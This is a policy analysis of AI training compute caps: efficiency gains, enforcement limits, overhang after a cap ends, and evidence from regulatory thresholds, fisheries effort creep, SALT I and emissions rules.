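It is unrealistic to assume that everyone benefits immediately from an innovation. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up, notes that their progress could slow substantially if leading companies keep innovations secret. They would still catch up eventually if some progress were shared.

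If half of all efficiency gains stay secret, measured on a log scale, which is roughly the split in the *Secret Sauce* analysis, unmonitored groups would need 8.4 years to reach dangerous capabilities without a cap and 6.6 years with a cap that induces efficiency gains. If the cap also made developers more secretive, so that about 60% of gains stayed secret, these groups would get there no sooner than without a cap. The added secrecy would make oversight harder but slow the spread of dangerous capabilities.

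That protection would disappear if someone leaked or stole the methods. The risk is greater if only one country has a cap, because a foreign developer could combine stolen methods with far more compute than the cap allows. The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, partly because Chinese companies would have worse American algorithms to steal. A cap that led American developers to find better algorithms would reduce that benefit.

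### Losing the ability to enforce a limit

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett considers how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Governments can lower a training limit to keep up with efficiency gains, but each time they do, inspectors must look for smaller clusters. Eventually, a dangerous model needs so little compute that someone could train it on a cluster that nobody monitors.

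*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) identifies detecting hidden computing capacity as the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the threshold falls. Existing methods struggle with small facilities, and it isn't clear whether better ones could overcome the problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes falling compute requirements as the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of governance. Lower requirements would also make it easier for a developer to avoid reporting altogether. In Barnett's extreme case, someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card, and limits on computation would probably be unworkable.

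Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse. A government can't make researchers forget a method, whereas a state that refuses inspections might later change its mind, and engineers might repair a monitoring system that someone had learned to defeat. There is also no clear point of no return, because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model will need until someone builds one. Governments might find out only after it was too late, so Barnett recommends acting early.

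Inspectors could enforce the research restrictions that Barnett expects to be necessary by tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government would find it hard to recruit many of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. Monitoring researchers would work much less well once AI systems could do the research themselves.

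However, governments can also lose control by letting the frontier advance too quickly. Barnett also rates the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte of storage, and no one has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

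In the scenario, leading developers build the dangerous model after 11 months without a cap and after 20 months under a cap that induces efficiency gains. Unmonitored groups become able to train it 10 months earlier with the cap than without it. Whether the cap helps depends partly on what governments expect leading developers to do with the model. Delaying its creation matters most if a leading developer would probably release it or let someone steal it, but the earlier spread of efficient methods matters more if leading developers would keep it secure.

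### When the cap ends

Some opponents of caps worry most about what happens when a cap ends. The capability that developers could then quickly add is called an overhang. Stein-Perlman argues in the AI Impacts post that an overhang matters only if the cap ends suddenly or developers evade it, and if they can then catch up to where they would have been without the cap. A cap could end suddenly if it expired without renewal, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it for fear of a rival's progress.

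Suppose efficiency grows fourfold a year and the cap in the scenario ends after 18 months. By then, effective compute at the cap has reached 8 × 10^25, just short of the dangerous level of 10^26. Training compute would have grown eightfold without the cap. If developers can make up all of that growth at once, their effective compute jumps to 6.4 × 10^26, compared with the 4.2 × 10^26 they would have had at that date without the cap.

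The capped developers overtake the uncapped path because of their induced gains. With only background gains, they would exactly match it. Even with induced gains, they fall short if they can't recover most of the missing compute. For example, if they can assemble only enough chips for a 2.8-fold increase, effective compute reaches 2.3 × 10^26.

A jump could be dangerous even if it took developers no further than they would have got without a cap. Without a cap, an eightfold rise in effective compute would take about ten months. After a sudden repeal, a developer might achieve it in one training run and pass straight through the dangerous level. People would then have little chance to study models just below that level, where safety research may be most useful.

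felipecalerof calls this rapid recovery a "snapback" and expects it to fall somewhat short of the path without a restriction. The main example is a six-month pause on training models above a certain capability, during which better chips and better algorithms both go partly unused. Under a compute cap, developers put better algorithms to use as soon as they find them. What accumulates is mainly the missing compute, so an equally long compute cap should produce a smaller jump than a pause on capability.

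The overhang also makes the cap harder to maintain. A developer that broke it after 18 months could multiply its effective compute by eight in one run, compared with four after a year. felipecalerof argues that as the temptation to break the cap grows, reaching the forbidden level also becomes cheaper, so more countries and companies can do it.

There are good reasons to doubt that developers would recover all the lost ground. Stein-Perlman points out that a 10^28 FLOP run would go better if the developer had done a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier. Less capable models would also have brought in less revenue and investment and been less useful to researchers. A long restriction could also slow hardware progress. felipecalerof notes that chipmakers improve partly through experience and large-scale production, so years of weaker demand would leave developers with fewer and less advanced chips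 when the restriction ended.

A cap on single runs leaves the most potential for a quick jump in capabilities when it ends, because developers can keep buying chips for experiments and for serving customers, then use many of them for one large run. A cap on hardware leaves far fewer chips for such a run. The AI Futures Project worries about this mainly with long international agreements, which could leave a lot of compute that nobody is using to advance AI. It calls this compute "dry tinder" and warns that progress could be extremely fast if such an agreement collapsed.

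Even people inside the companies might not be able to predict the size of the jump. Methods developed under the cap might work poorly in larger runs, and then developers would gain less than calculated. But a method that gave modest gains at 10^25 FLOP could also turn out to be powerful at 10^26, where no one would have been allowed to test it.

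## How firms behave just below regulatory thresholds

No government has capped training compute, so nobody has observed how AI developers respond to one. But tax codes, labour laws and banking rules contain many numerical thresholds, and economists have measured how companies behave near them. Some companies change their operations, some change only their paperwork, and many do nothing.

### Finding a response in the data

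In a large economy, the number of firms usually falls smoothly as size increases. If a law adds duties at 100 employees and some firms stay small to avoid them, there will be too many firms just below 100 and too few just above. Economists call the surplus bunching. To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to the sizes that the law shouldn't affect, use the curve to estimate how many firms of each size there would have been without the law, and compare that with the actual count. These counts are invented:

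| Employees | Firms expected without the law | Firms observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–89 | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| 90–94 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 95–99 | 85 | 175 | +90 |
| 100–104 | 80 | 20 | −60 |
| 105–109 | 75 | 45 | −30 |
| 110–114 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The 90 extra firms below the threshold match the 90 missing above it, which suggests that firms moved from above to below. If each firm is counted at the middle of its size band, 60 of them gave up about 5 employees and 30 gave up about 10, an average of 6.7. The shortage ends at 110 employees, so firms that wanted to be larger than that apparently preferred to accept the new duties. Another 65 firms with 100 to 109 employees also accepted them, although others that would have been the same size avoided them.

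The curve is the least reliable part of the estimate because nobody can observe the economy without the law. Data from before the threshold existed, or from similar firms that it doesn't cover, helps. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* (Marx, 2018) shows that estimates can also be biased when firms make the same choice year after year, and that standard methods exaggerated bunching among charities.

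### When staying below pays

A threshold creates a notch if crossing it makes a firm's total costs jump. Income tax brackets usually don't create notches, because the higher rate applies only to income above the threshold.

Suppose a firm would make the most profit with n* employees, and that its yearly profit is lower by k(n* − n)² if it has n employees instead. Any firm that reaches N employees must also pay F a year to comply with a law. A firm that would like to be larger than N can either grow to n* and pay F, or stop just short of N and lose about k(n* − N)². Staying below pays if

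k(n* − N)² < F, or n* − N < √(F / k)

In the invented example, firms stay below the threshold if they would otherwise exceed it by up to 10 employees. If k is $100, the law must cost them about $100 × 10², or $10,000 a year. A law costing a quarter as much would still hold back firms that would otherwise exceed the threshold by up to 5 employees. Cheap rules can have a visible effect because a firm loses very little profit by going without the last few employees.

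The formula also shows why bunching doesn't directly reveal the cost of a rule. The data show how far above the threshold the shortage extends, but that distance depends on the ratio of F to k, so an expensive rule that is hard to avoid can produce the same pattern as a cheap rule that is easy to avoid.

Under a compute trigger, F is the cost of the extra tests and reports. A developer whose ideal training run is slightly over the line may trim it, while one that wants ten times as much compute will probably cross. If better algorithms let a developer do nearly as well with less compute, k falls and staying below becomes worthwhile for more developers. Under a hard cap, F is effectively infinite, so every developer that obeys the law stays below.

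### Staying small

French firms that reach 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee, start a profit-sharing plan and send the authorities detailed monthly reports on their employment contracts. Dismissing ten or more people at once also becomes more expensive.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, looked for this effect in French tax records from 1995 to 2007, mainly for about 200,000 manufacturers. They found a surplus of firms starting at around 46 employees and peaking at 49, and a shortage from 50 to about 59. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12% still had exactly 49 a year later, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52. Firms just below the threshold were also unusually productive for their size, as expected if some of them would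 otherwise have grown.

Even above 59 employees, there are fewer firms of each size than the pattern among small firms would predict. A one-off cost at 50 employees wouldn't cause that, so Garicano and colleagues infer that most of the burden grows with each extra worker. They estimate that this part is equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour, while the jump in cost at the threshold is only about a fifth of one worker's wage. The 2.3% estimate depends on an assumption about how quickly firms become less efficient as they grow, and the other values they tried give estimates from 0.7% to 5.9%.

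Garicano and colleagues doubt that false reporting of headcount explains much of the bunching below the threshold. France employed roughly one inspector for every hundred firms with ten or more workers, and firms near the threshold also changed their working hours and investment, which they had no obvious reason to misreport.

American banks behave in a similar way. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added duties for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. These include supervision by the consumer finance regulator and limits on the fees banks earn from debit cards, according to ICLE (2026), a policy group critical of such thresholds. At first, banks that stayed above $10 billion for four consecutive quarters also had to run annual stress tests and publish the results, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Congress raised the threshold for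 those tests to $250 billion in 2018.

Researchers at the New York Fed looked at banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets in the five years before and after the act. According to MReport, a trade publication, the share of quarterly observations below $10 billion rose from 48% before the act to 77% after it. There was no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion, so a general change in bank size is an unlikely explanation.

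Some of these banks may still plan to cross the threshold later. Vincent Hui, a consultant quoted by MReport, believes that banks are delaying while they prepare for the costs. ICLE notes that banks also respond by restructuring or by growing through mergers, and a merger can take a bank well past the threshold in one step. A developer under a compute trigger could similarly wait below it, then cross it with a training run far above the threshold.

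Firms' statements about a regulation's burden are a poor guide to its size. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023) used 19 years of bank reports to estimate the cost of the Dodd-Frank rules from how banks bunched below the $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds. The estimated costs were substantial, but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. AI developers' warnings about what a compute rule would make them do deserve similar caution.

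### Thresholds that firms mostly ignore

In the United States, some securities rules apply only above a threshold, such as $75 million, in a company's public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors. *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* finds no bunching of companies just below $75 million from 1993 to 2002, before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act added to the burden on listed companies. Modest bunching appeared afterwards, mostly before 2010, and practically disappeared from 2010 to 2015. According to the study, this is a reason to doubt widespread claims that the rules are very burdensome, but weak bunching doesn't prove that the rules cost companies little, because nobody can observe what it costs a company to hold down its public float.

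*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2021) reports significant bunching around several thresholds of this kind. Its cost estimates use the thresholds at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million, according to a 2021 CLS Blue Sky Blog post of the same title. Ewens, Xiao and Xu compare the distribution of companies before and after each rule took effect, then calculate the cost from a model of how much a company loses by distorting its own financing. Columbia Business School gives their estimate as 1.2% to 1.8% of a company's market value near certain thresholds. The two studies differ partly in how they estimate the size of the response and partly in how much they infer from it.

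Firms' response to thresholds is unusually clear in France. Garicano and colleagues cite research on Italy, Portugal, Sri Lanka and India which found that firms grew more slowly just below a threshold, but that the overall distribution of firm sizes hardly changed. They suggest several possible reasons, including overlapping rules, uneven enforcement and poor employment data. Economists measuring these responses have good reason to choose thresholds where a response is already visible, so the best-known results probably overstate the effect of a typical threshold.

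### Changing the label

China rewards companies for reaching a research spending threshold, rather than for staying below one. Since 2008, a company that qualifies as a high-tech enterprise has paid 15% tax on its profits instead of the usual 25%. To qualify, it must spend at least 3% of its sales revenue on research and development if it is large, 4% if it is medium-sized and 6% if it is small.

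In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Companies bunched at the R&D threshold for their own size group and not at the other two. Large foreign-owned companies are a useful check. They already paid low taxes before 2008 and didn't bunch then, but they began bunching at 3% once the reform removed their other tax advantages.

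In the simplest version of their model, it is possible to work out how far a company would go to qualify. Let x be the share of sales it would spend on research without the tax cut, divided by the share it needs. Let T be the factor by which the tax cut raises after-tax profit (0.85 / 0.75, or 1.13), and let a be the percentage by which 1% more research raises expected profit. Ignoring the costs of applying and of expanding research quickly, qualifying pays if

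(T × x^(1−a)) / a − 1 ≥ x(1/a − 1)

The left side is the value of spending exactly the required amount and getting the tax cut, after paying for the research. The right side is the value of spending what the company would otherwise have chosen. Both are measured in multiples of the required research budget. With Chen and colleagues' estimates, a is about 0.36, and a large company would raise its research spending to 3% of sales if it would otherwise have spent at least 1.1%. They estimate from the actual distribution that the response starts at about 0.9%.

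In 2011, about half of the large companies within reach of the threshold stayed below it, as did nearly 80% of the small ones. To qualify for the tax cut, a company also has to employ enough graduates, sell enough high-tech products and pass a special audit, and for many the cut may not have been worth it. Counting companies that did not respond, reported research spending in the affected range rose by about 25% at large companies, 17% at medium-sized ones and 10% at small ones.

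Some of this increase was not research. Chinese accounting rules put research under administrative expenses, along with expenses such as office equipment, business travel and managers' salaries. At the threshold, large companies' other administrative expenses drop suddenly by 0.8% of sales, more than a quarter of the 3% they need to report as research. Some companies may really have cut those expenses or started keeping better accounts, but the obvious explanation is that they relabelled ordinary spending as research. Chen and colleagues estimate that on average 24.2% of reported research was relabelled, with the share ranging from about 4% at the tenth percentile to 42% at the ninetieth.

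The rest was real research, which in their model rose by 16.4% at the median company that joined the programme. They also estimate that doubling research raises productivity by 9%, so this increase would raise it by only about 1.4%.

Companies don't seem to have manipulated their sales figures, although reporting lower sales would also have raised their ratio of research spending to sales. China's tax authority keeps the invoices from transactions between companies, which makes sales much harder to misreport than the purpose of an expense.

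Compute records have a similar weakness. A cloud provider can confirm how many chips a developer used and for how long, but usually has to rely on the developer to say whether the work was an experiment or part of a final run. Under a single-run cap, a developer would have a reason to call some of its final training an experiment. Anthropic's proposed framework includes a threshold of $1 billion in annual AI research spending, which would give a company near that amount a reason to record research as something else, the reverse of what the Chinese firms did.

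### Redesigning the product to fit the rule

Japan's fuel-economy targets fall in steps as a car's weight rises. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that cars under 1,250 kg must travel 16 km on a litre of fuel and cars at or above that weight only 14 km. A manufacturer whose 1,240 kg car manages 15 km can comply by improving the engine or by adding 10 kg, which qualifies the car for the lower target.

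Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found that a fuel-economy rule made cars heavier. Their bunching analysis of the years 2001 to 2013 shows large distortions to weight. An earlier draft of the paper points out that extra weight makes a car use more fuel and do more harm in accidents. Manufacturers could therefore comply with the rule by making cars that used more fuel. Because the cars really were heavier, weighing them more carefully would not have helped the regulator.

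Companies can also split up to stay below a threshold. A French business that wants 50 employees can divide them between two subsidiaries of 25, though this adds work because each subsidiary needs its own accounts and has to operate independently. Garicano and colleagues find a clear drop in the number of firms at 50 employees even among firms that belong to no larger group, so splitting can't account for all of the bunching. But the drop is less pronounced when they count each group's subsidiaries as one firm, which suggests that some companies may split. The equivalent under a compute cap would be splitting up a training run.

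### Which responses resemble efficiency research

The responses in these studies fall into three groups, each with a counterpart under a compute cap:

| Response | In other industries | Under a compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| Real change in the activity | A bank keeps its assets below $10 billion | A developer trains a weaker model |
| Changed reporting | A Chinese company records office costs as research | A developer records final training as an experiment |
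| Redesign to fit the measure | A carmaker adds weight | A developer splits a run, or finds a method that needs fewer FLOP |

Efficiency research fits best in the third group. The developer truthfully reports a FLOP count below the cap, while the capability the cap was meant to restrain keeps rising. Unlike splitting a run, a better algorithm is useful even without a cap. A carmaker would probably stop adding weight if the rule were repealed, but a developer would keep using the better algorithm and could combine it with more compute.

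The closest parallel is probably a less noticeable change at the French firms. Just below 50 employees, average hours per worker rise from about 1,650 to 1,710 a year (3.6%), and investment per worker also rises. These firms get more work out of each person the law counts, much as a capped developer would try to get more capability out of each FLOP. The increase in hours is small, partly because French law also limits the working week.

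Firms can also lengthen hours or buy new machines immediately, but they can't use a more efficient algorithm until someone discovers it. None of these studies measures a new technique that a company developed because of a threshold. The Chinese tax cut led to more research, but only because it paid companies directly for doing it. A compute cap offers no such payment, so the extra research would have to be worthwhile for its results alone.

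Some French evidence suggests that regulatory thresholds can instead discourage innovation. ITIF (2021), a technology policy institute, describes a study by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen of more than 150,000 firms between 1994 and 2007. They measured innovation by patent applications and found that the rules at 50 employees discouraged it among firms just below the threshold. A successful invention usually helps a firm grow, which would have pushed these firms over the threshold. Garicano and colleagues raise the possibility that such rules also encourage a few firms to aim for a breakthrough large enough to carry them well past the threshold.

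This result doesn't transfer directly to a compute cap, because a better algorithm brings in revenue without adding to the FLOP count. It is more relevant to laws that also use a financial threshold, such as California's SB 53, which sets one at $500 million in annual revenue. A profitable invention could push a developer just under that amount over it and subject the developer to extra duties, even if its training runs stayed the same size.

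### From thousands of firms to a few developers

The bunching method won't work well for AI. Suppose past trends predict two new models just above a compute trigger in a given year, and none appear. If developers chose independently, this would happen by chance about 14% of the time, even with none of them avoiding the trigger. But developers watch one another closely, so a shared reason, such as a delayed generation of chips, could keep them all out of that range. In France, by contrast, a few unusual firms don't change the pattern.

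The pattern in France is also fairly stable, while training compute has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer's largest run doubles from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP in six months. The developer might never train a model between those two sizes because it trains large models less often than every six months. Fitting a curve to last year's models wouldn't show what this year's would have looked like without the rule.

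Developers can control the regulated number more precisely than banks or employers can. A bank's assets change when customers deposit money or borrowers default, but a developer can stop training at any FLOP count. Models trained just under a hard cap would therefore show only that developers were obeying it, since their FLOP counts would be nearly the same whether developers had doubled their efficiency research or abandoned it.

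Measuring efficiency directly wouldn't resolve the question either. If a cap raised efficiency growth from threefold to fourfold a year, as in the earlier scenario, estimates of background gains vary too widely for the increase to be detectable.

The reasoning behind the notch applies to a single developer as well as to thousands of firms. A regulator could ask each developer how much compute it wants, what compliance would cost, and how much worse its model would be at the threshold. Developers would have reasons to exaggerate, as the banks apparently did, but the regulator could partly check their answers against their chip orders and earlier training runs.

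A low response rate might also matter less under a compute cap. When half of China's eligible large companies ignored the tax cut, the country got correspondingly less additional research. If most AI developers ignored a cap's incentive to do more efficiency research, a single developer that responded could still find a method that all of them later adopted. That developer would need enough compute left for the experiments, and the method would have to become public or leak.

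## What happens when only one input is capped

Fisheries regulators have long used limits that work much like a compute cap. They restrict the number of boats, the size of each boat or its days at sea, and leave crews free to improve everything else. Similarly, arms-control negotiators in 1972 limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. By contrast, the governments that wrote emissions rules wanted companies to innovate.

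### Fishing effort and catching power

A regulator who limits boats and days controls what biologists call nominal effort. The pressure on the fish depends on effective effort, which also reflects how much a boat can catch in a day. Eigaard (2010), in *Management challenges from technological development in commercial fisheries*, splits the catch of a fishing trip into three factors:

catch = q × density × effort utilisation

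Here q is catchability, which depends largely on the gear; density is the number of fish where the boat fishes; and effort utilisation is the share of the trip spent fishing.

Technology can raise all three without adding a boat or a day to the official count. A boat that tows two small nets side by side sweeps a path about a third wider than it could with one large net. Satellite navigation and plotters, which help crews return to good fishing grounds, raised fishing power in an Australian prawn fishery by 12% within three years. Danish seine fishermen say that over 25 years, better winches and hydraulics doubled the ratio of their fishing time to their other time at sea.

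Biologists call the result effort creep, or technological creep. Effective effort is nominal effort multiplied by a growing efficiency factor, so it is the counterpart of effective compute.

Some of the creep would happen under any rules, because crews always want to catch more at lower cost. But Squires, Maunder and colleagues, in *Effort rights-based management*, explain why limits on effort add to it. An owner with a fixed number of fishing days earns more by catching more each day, and so has reason to invest in whatever the rule doesn't limit, which economists call "capital stuffing". If the limit is on tonnage instead, the owner earns more by catching the fish more cheaply or selling them at a better price.

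Effective effort can also rise without anyone buying new equipment. If owners can trade fishing days, the days tend to go to the most efficient boats. Government buy-back schemes have a similar effect, since the boats that leave are often the oldest and least efficient. Removing a tenth of the boats then removes less than a tenth of the catching power.

### Measuring the creep

Catch per day can rise because boats have improved or because there are more fish, so researchers have to separate the two. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* calculated how much catch per unit of effort had risen independently of the amount of fish, and found an average of 3.5% a year. The rise was much faster among small-scale fishers than in industrial fleets. A review article, *Technological Development and Fisheries Management*, puts the average at 3.2%. Another review of more than 50 studies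 found about 2%, according to SeafoodSource's *Technological creep doubles commercial fishing capacity every 35 years*.

| Estimate | Yearly rise in catching power | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| Review reported by SeafoodSource | 2% | 35 |
| *Technological Development and Fisheries Management* | 3.2% | 22 |
| Global database, all fleets | 3.5% | 20 |
| Global database, industrial fleets | 1.4% | 50 |
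| Global database, small-scale fleets | 5% | 14 |

Scherrer and Galbraith (2020), in *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections*, write down what a regulator must do to keep up:

permitted effort = target fishing mortality / q

If overall catching power rises by 3.2% a year, a regulator has to cut permitted fishing effort by 27% over ten years to keep fishing mortality (the rate at which fishing removes fish from the stock) constant. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a regulator has to cut the compute cap by two thirds every year to keep effective compute constant. A fishing regulator can therefore leave a limit unchanged for several years with little harm, but a compute regulator can't.

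Scherrer and Galbraith compare the regulator's task to a Red Queen race, in which one has to keep running to stay in the same place. In their simulations, which assume that catchability grows by 5% a year, weak regulation can look successful for a while because better technology keeps catches and profits up even as the amount of fish in the sea continues to fall.

### Induced creep and background creep

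The Faroe Islands switched from catch limits to limits on fishing days in 1996, so gradual increases in fishing power can be compared before and after the change. Eigaard used logbooks from 1986 to 2002 for five large longliners, boats that fish with thousands of baited hooks on a line. The boats set about 1.3% more hooks per fishing day each year, after allowing for differences between boats and fishing depths. The limit on days didn't restrict the number of hooks, so this increase weakened it.

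But the limits on days don't seem to have caused the increase. The number of hooks per day grew by about 1.5% a year before the Faroes introduced catch limits, 1.9% under catch limits, and 0.8% or 0.9% under the limits on days. Eigaard doubts that these rates really differ, since they come from five boats, but there is no sign that growth sped up under the limits on days.

The most valuable improvements also came mostly before the switch. Between about 1990 and 1996, crews adopted skewed hooks and swivels that let the hooks turn freely on the line. Eigaard compared each boat's catch per hook before, during and after the change, allowing for the year, month and fishing area. Haddock catches per hook rose by 49%, while cod catches didn't change noticeably. A hook that catches more easily probably matters much more for haddock, which nibble at the bait, than for cod, which swallow it whole.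 Eigaard concludes that economic and technological forces drove most of the improvement, with the management system playing a smaller part.

Faroese trawlers that fish for saithe in pairs responded differently to the same reform. Eigaard reports that their catch per day rose by 50% after the switch to effort limits, because owners replaced old boats with modern ones of the same nominal capacity. The new boats could tow faster and for longer. The owners mostly bought better equipment that already existed. This is a good example of an induced gain, although a larger saithe stock would also have raised the catch per day.

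In Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery, the regulator controlled a combined measure of boat size and engine power from 1985 to 2001. Kompas, Che and Grafton (2003), in *Technical efficiency of input controls*, used records of individual boats from the 1990s to estimate the most a boat could catch with given inputs, and how far each one fell short. They found that fishers had substituted longer nets, which the rule did not restrict, for boat size and engine power. Boats with longer nets were less efficient, so the nets helped owners get around the limit but were a poor replacement for size and power.

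### How fishery managers responded

Managers of the prawn fishery first tried to counter the creep by cutting the number of licences, which fell from 302 in 1985 to 52 in 2007, according to FRDC's *NPF Tiger Prawn Fishery Adaptation Strategy Workshop Report*. But Dichmont (2006) wrote in *Management strategies for an input-controlled fishery* that rising efficiency had fully offset past reductions in effort.

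The total cut in fishing days may have been large enough to outpace the creep eventually. WhichFish's *Commonwealth Northern Prawn Fishery* reports that fishing fell from more than 40,000 days in 1981 to about 7,500 over the following three decades. To offset that cut, catching power per day would have had to rise by nearly 6% a year for 30 years, faster than any of the averages above.

Around 2000, the regulator also switched from counting boat size and engine power to counting the length of the headrope, the rope along the top of the net's mouth. The Australian Fisheries Management Authority (AFMA) still limits the total amount of net and the length of the season. Each gear right currently allows 9 cm of headrope for a boat towing two nets but only 8.1 cm for a boat towing four. An owner who switches from two nets to four therefore loses a tenth of the headrope, presumably because four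 nets catch more than two for the same total length.

That adjustment works only for changes the regulator knows about and can measure. The Northern Prawn Fishery's official record of catching power needed a review decades after the fishery began limiting inputs (Parker, Deng and colleagues, 2023, *Revision of the Northern Prawn Trawl Fishery fishing power data series*). The stock assessment in AFMA's *Status of the Northern Prawn Fishery tiger prawn fishery* (2023) still presents two versions of that record, one low and one medium to high.

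Many of the details that matter are easy to see but missing from official records. Marchal, Andersen and colleagues found in *Impact of technological creep on fishing effort and fishing mortality* that unrecorded features such as the type of rope under the net, the crew size and the number of winches may substantially affect catches in European fleets. A regulator could start recording such features, since an inspector can count winches on a boat in harbour.

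Creep can hide how much damage has been done, as well as its cause. For *Technological creep masks continued decline in a lobster (Homarus gammarus) fishery* (2022), Kleiven, Espeland and colleagues fished with both old and modern traps to measure how much traps had improved. After correcting for that improvement, they estimate that lobster numbers fell by 92% between 1928 and 2019. Without the correction, the estimate is 70%, which would mean that almost four times as many lobsters were left.

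Squires and colleagues write that regulators can also add limits on gear, close areas to fishing, or combine effort limits with catch limits. But each new restriction makes fishing more expensive. Four Australian rock lobster fisheries had been able to control total effort, but they moved from tradable traps to catch quotas, mainly because the growing number of input restrictions had become inefficient.

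A catch quota limits the harm more directly, but a regulator needs an estimate of the fish stock to set one. That estimate often relies on catch per day, so creep can distort it too. The Faroes moved away from catch limits partly because the right limit for each species was hard to forecast in a mixed fishery. A regulator who replaced a compute cap with a limit on capability would similarly have to measure capability well.

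### Launchers and warheads

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement as part of SALT I, the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. It froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers and limited the number of launchers on submarines, but it did not limit how many warheads each missile carried.

Both countries then put multiple independently targetable warheads, known as MIRVs, on many of their missiles. The American Minuteman III carried three and the submarine-launched Poseidon usually about ten. Approximate figures for American missiles before and after the change are:

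| | Launchers | Separate targets before MIRVs | Separate targets in the late 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 1,054 | 1,054 | 2,154 |
| Submarine missiles | 656 | 656 | about 5,100 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | about 7,250 |

The number of targets that American missiles could attack rose more than fourfold without any increase in launchers. (The "before" figure counts the three warheads on some Polaris missiles as one, because they couldn't aim at separate targets.)

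Almost all of the American gain from MIRVs would have happened without the 1972 limit on launchers. The United States began developing MIRVs in the 1960s, first flight-tested them in 1968 and put them into service in 1970. American planners wanted to overwhelm Soviet missile defences and cover more targets without buying more missiles. The number of American launchers had also been flat since 1967, so the limit didn't stop an ongoing build-up.

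The limit may have mattered more for the Soviet Union, which had been adding launchers quickly. It first flight-tested MIRVs in 1973, so soon after the agreement that design work must have started earlier, and deployed them from the middle of the decade. The limit on launchers gave Soviet planners a stronger reason to put more warheads on each missile, but they also had the American example to follow. Nobody can say how many MIRVs they would have deployed without the agreement.

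Even if SALT I caused none of this, it failed to restrain the number of warheads. The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have limited missiles with MIRVs and the number of warheads per missile, but the United States never ratified it. The START I treaty of 1991 finally limited total warheads. By then, both countries had built their forces around MIRVs, so MIRVs were harder to give up than they would have been in 1972.

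### Rules meant to encourage innovation

In 2005 the European Union started a carbon market that limits total emissions from power plants and heavy industry. Companies need a permit for every tonne they emit and can trade permits with each other. A company that finds a cleaner way to produce something can sell the permits it no longer needs.

Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, tested whether Europe's carbon market led companies to invent more low-carbon technology. Low-carbon patenting rose sharply across Europe after 2005 for other reasons too, so a simple comparison over time would have been misleading. They instead compared similar companies that faced different rules because the market covers only plants above certain sizes. For example, one company may have a plant just large enough to be covered, while another has several smaller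 plants that are not.

The study matched regulated companies with unregulated ones that had similar characteristics and patenting histories before 2005, then compared the patents each group filed afterwards. The carbon market raised low-carbon patenting among regulated companies by up to 10%, without reducing their other patents. The study found no sign that the market affected patenting by companies outside it. Because regulated companies file only a small share of all low-carbon patents, the market raised low-carbon patenting across Europe by less than 1%.

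This is the clearest measurement of induced innovation among the cases here, and the effect is modest. The measurement covers only the market's early years, when permits were sometimes very cheap, and a patent count is a poor measure of how useful inventions are. Matching also can't rule out hidden differences between the two groups. A compute cap could have a larger effect, since developers can't buy permits to exceed it.

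American fuel-economy standards show what can happen to technical progress when a standard doesn't change. In *Automobiles on Steroids* (2011), the economist Christopher Knittel estimated how car makers trade fuel economy against weight and engine power. He then measured how much fuel economy improved from year to year for cars of a given weight and power.

Knittel found that fuel economy could have risen by almost 60% between 1980 and 2006 if cars had kept their 1980 weight and power. Instead, it rose by about 15%, while horsepower roughly doubled and average weight rose by about a quarter. On a logarithmic scale, only about 30% of the potential improvement went into fuel economy.

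Buyers wanted larger and faster cars, and the standard gave manufacturers little reason not to build them. The requirement for passenger cars was 27.5 miles per gallon in 1990 and still the same in 2010. Knittel found that technical progress was fastest in the early 1980s, when the standard was getting stricter. That is consistent with induced innovation, but fuel was also expensive then, which gives car makers the same incentive.

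### What the cases have in common

| | Fishing effort | SALT I | EU carbon market | US fuel economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How easily could regulated parties substitute? | Gradually, through better boats and gear | Easily, once they had MIRVs | At a cost, through cleaner production | Easily, between economy, weight and power |
| How visible was it? | Partly; officials often didn't record it | Flight tests were visible, but warheads on a deployed missile were hard to count | Emissions were reported; research was less visible | Very; manufacturers publish weight and power |
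| Did regulators update the limit? | In some fisheries | Only through later treaties | Yes, the cap now falls every year | Hardly at all for cars from 1990 to 2010 |
| Did the harm fall? | Mixed; Faroese cod and haddock declined | No, warheads multiplied | Emissions fell substantially, partly for other reasons | Fuel use per mile fell, but far less than it could have |

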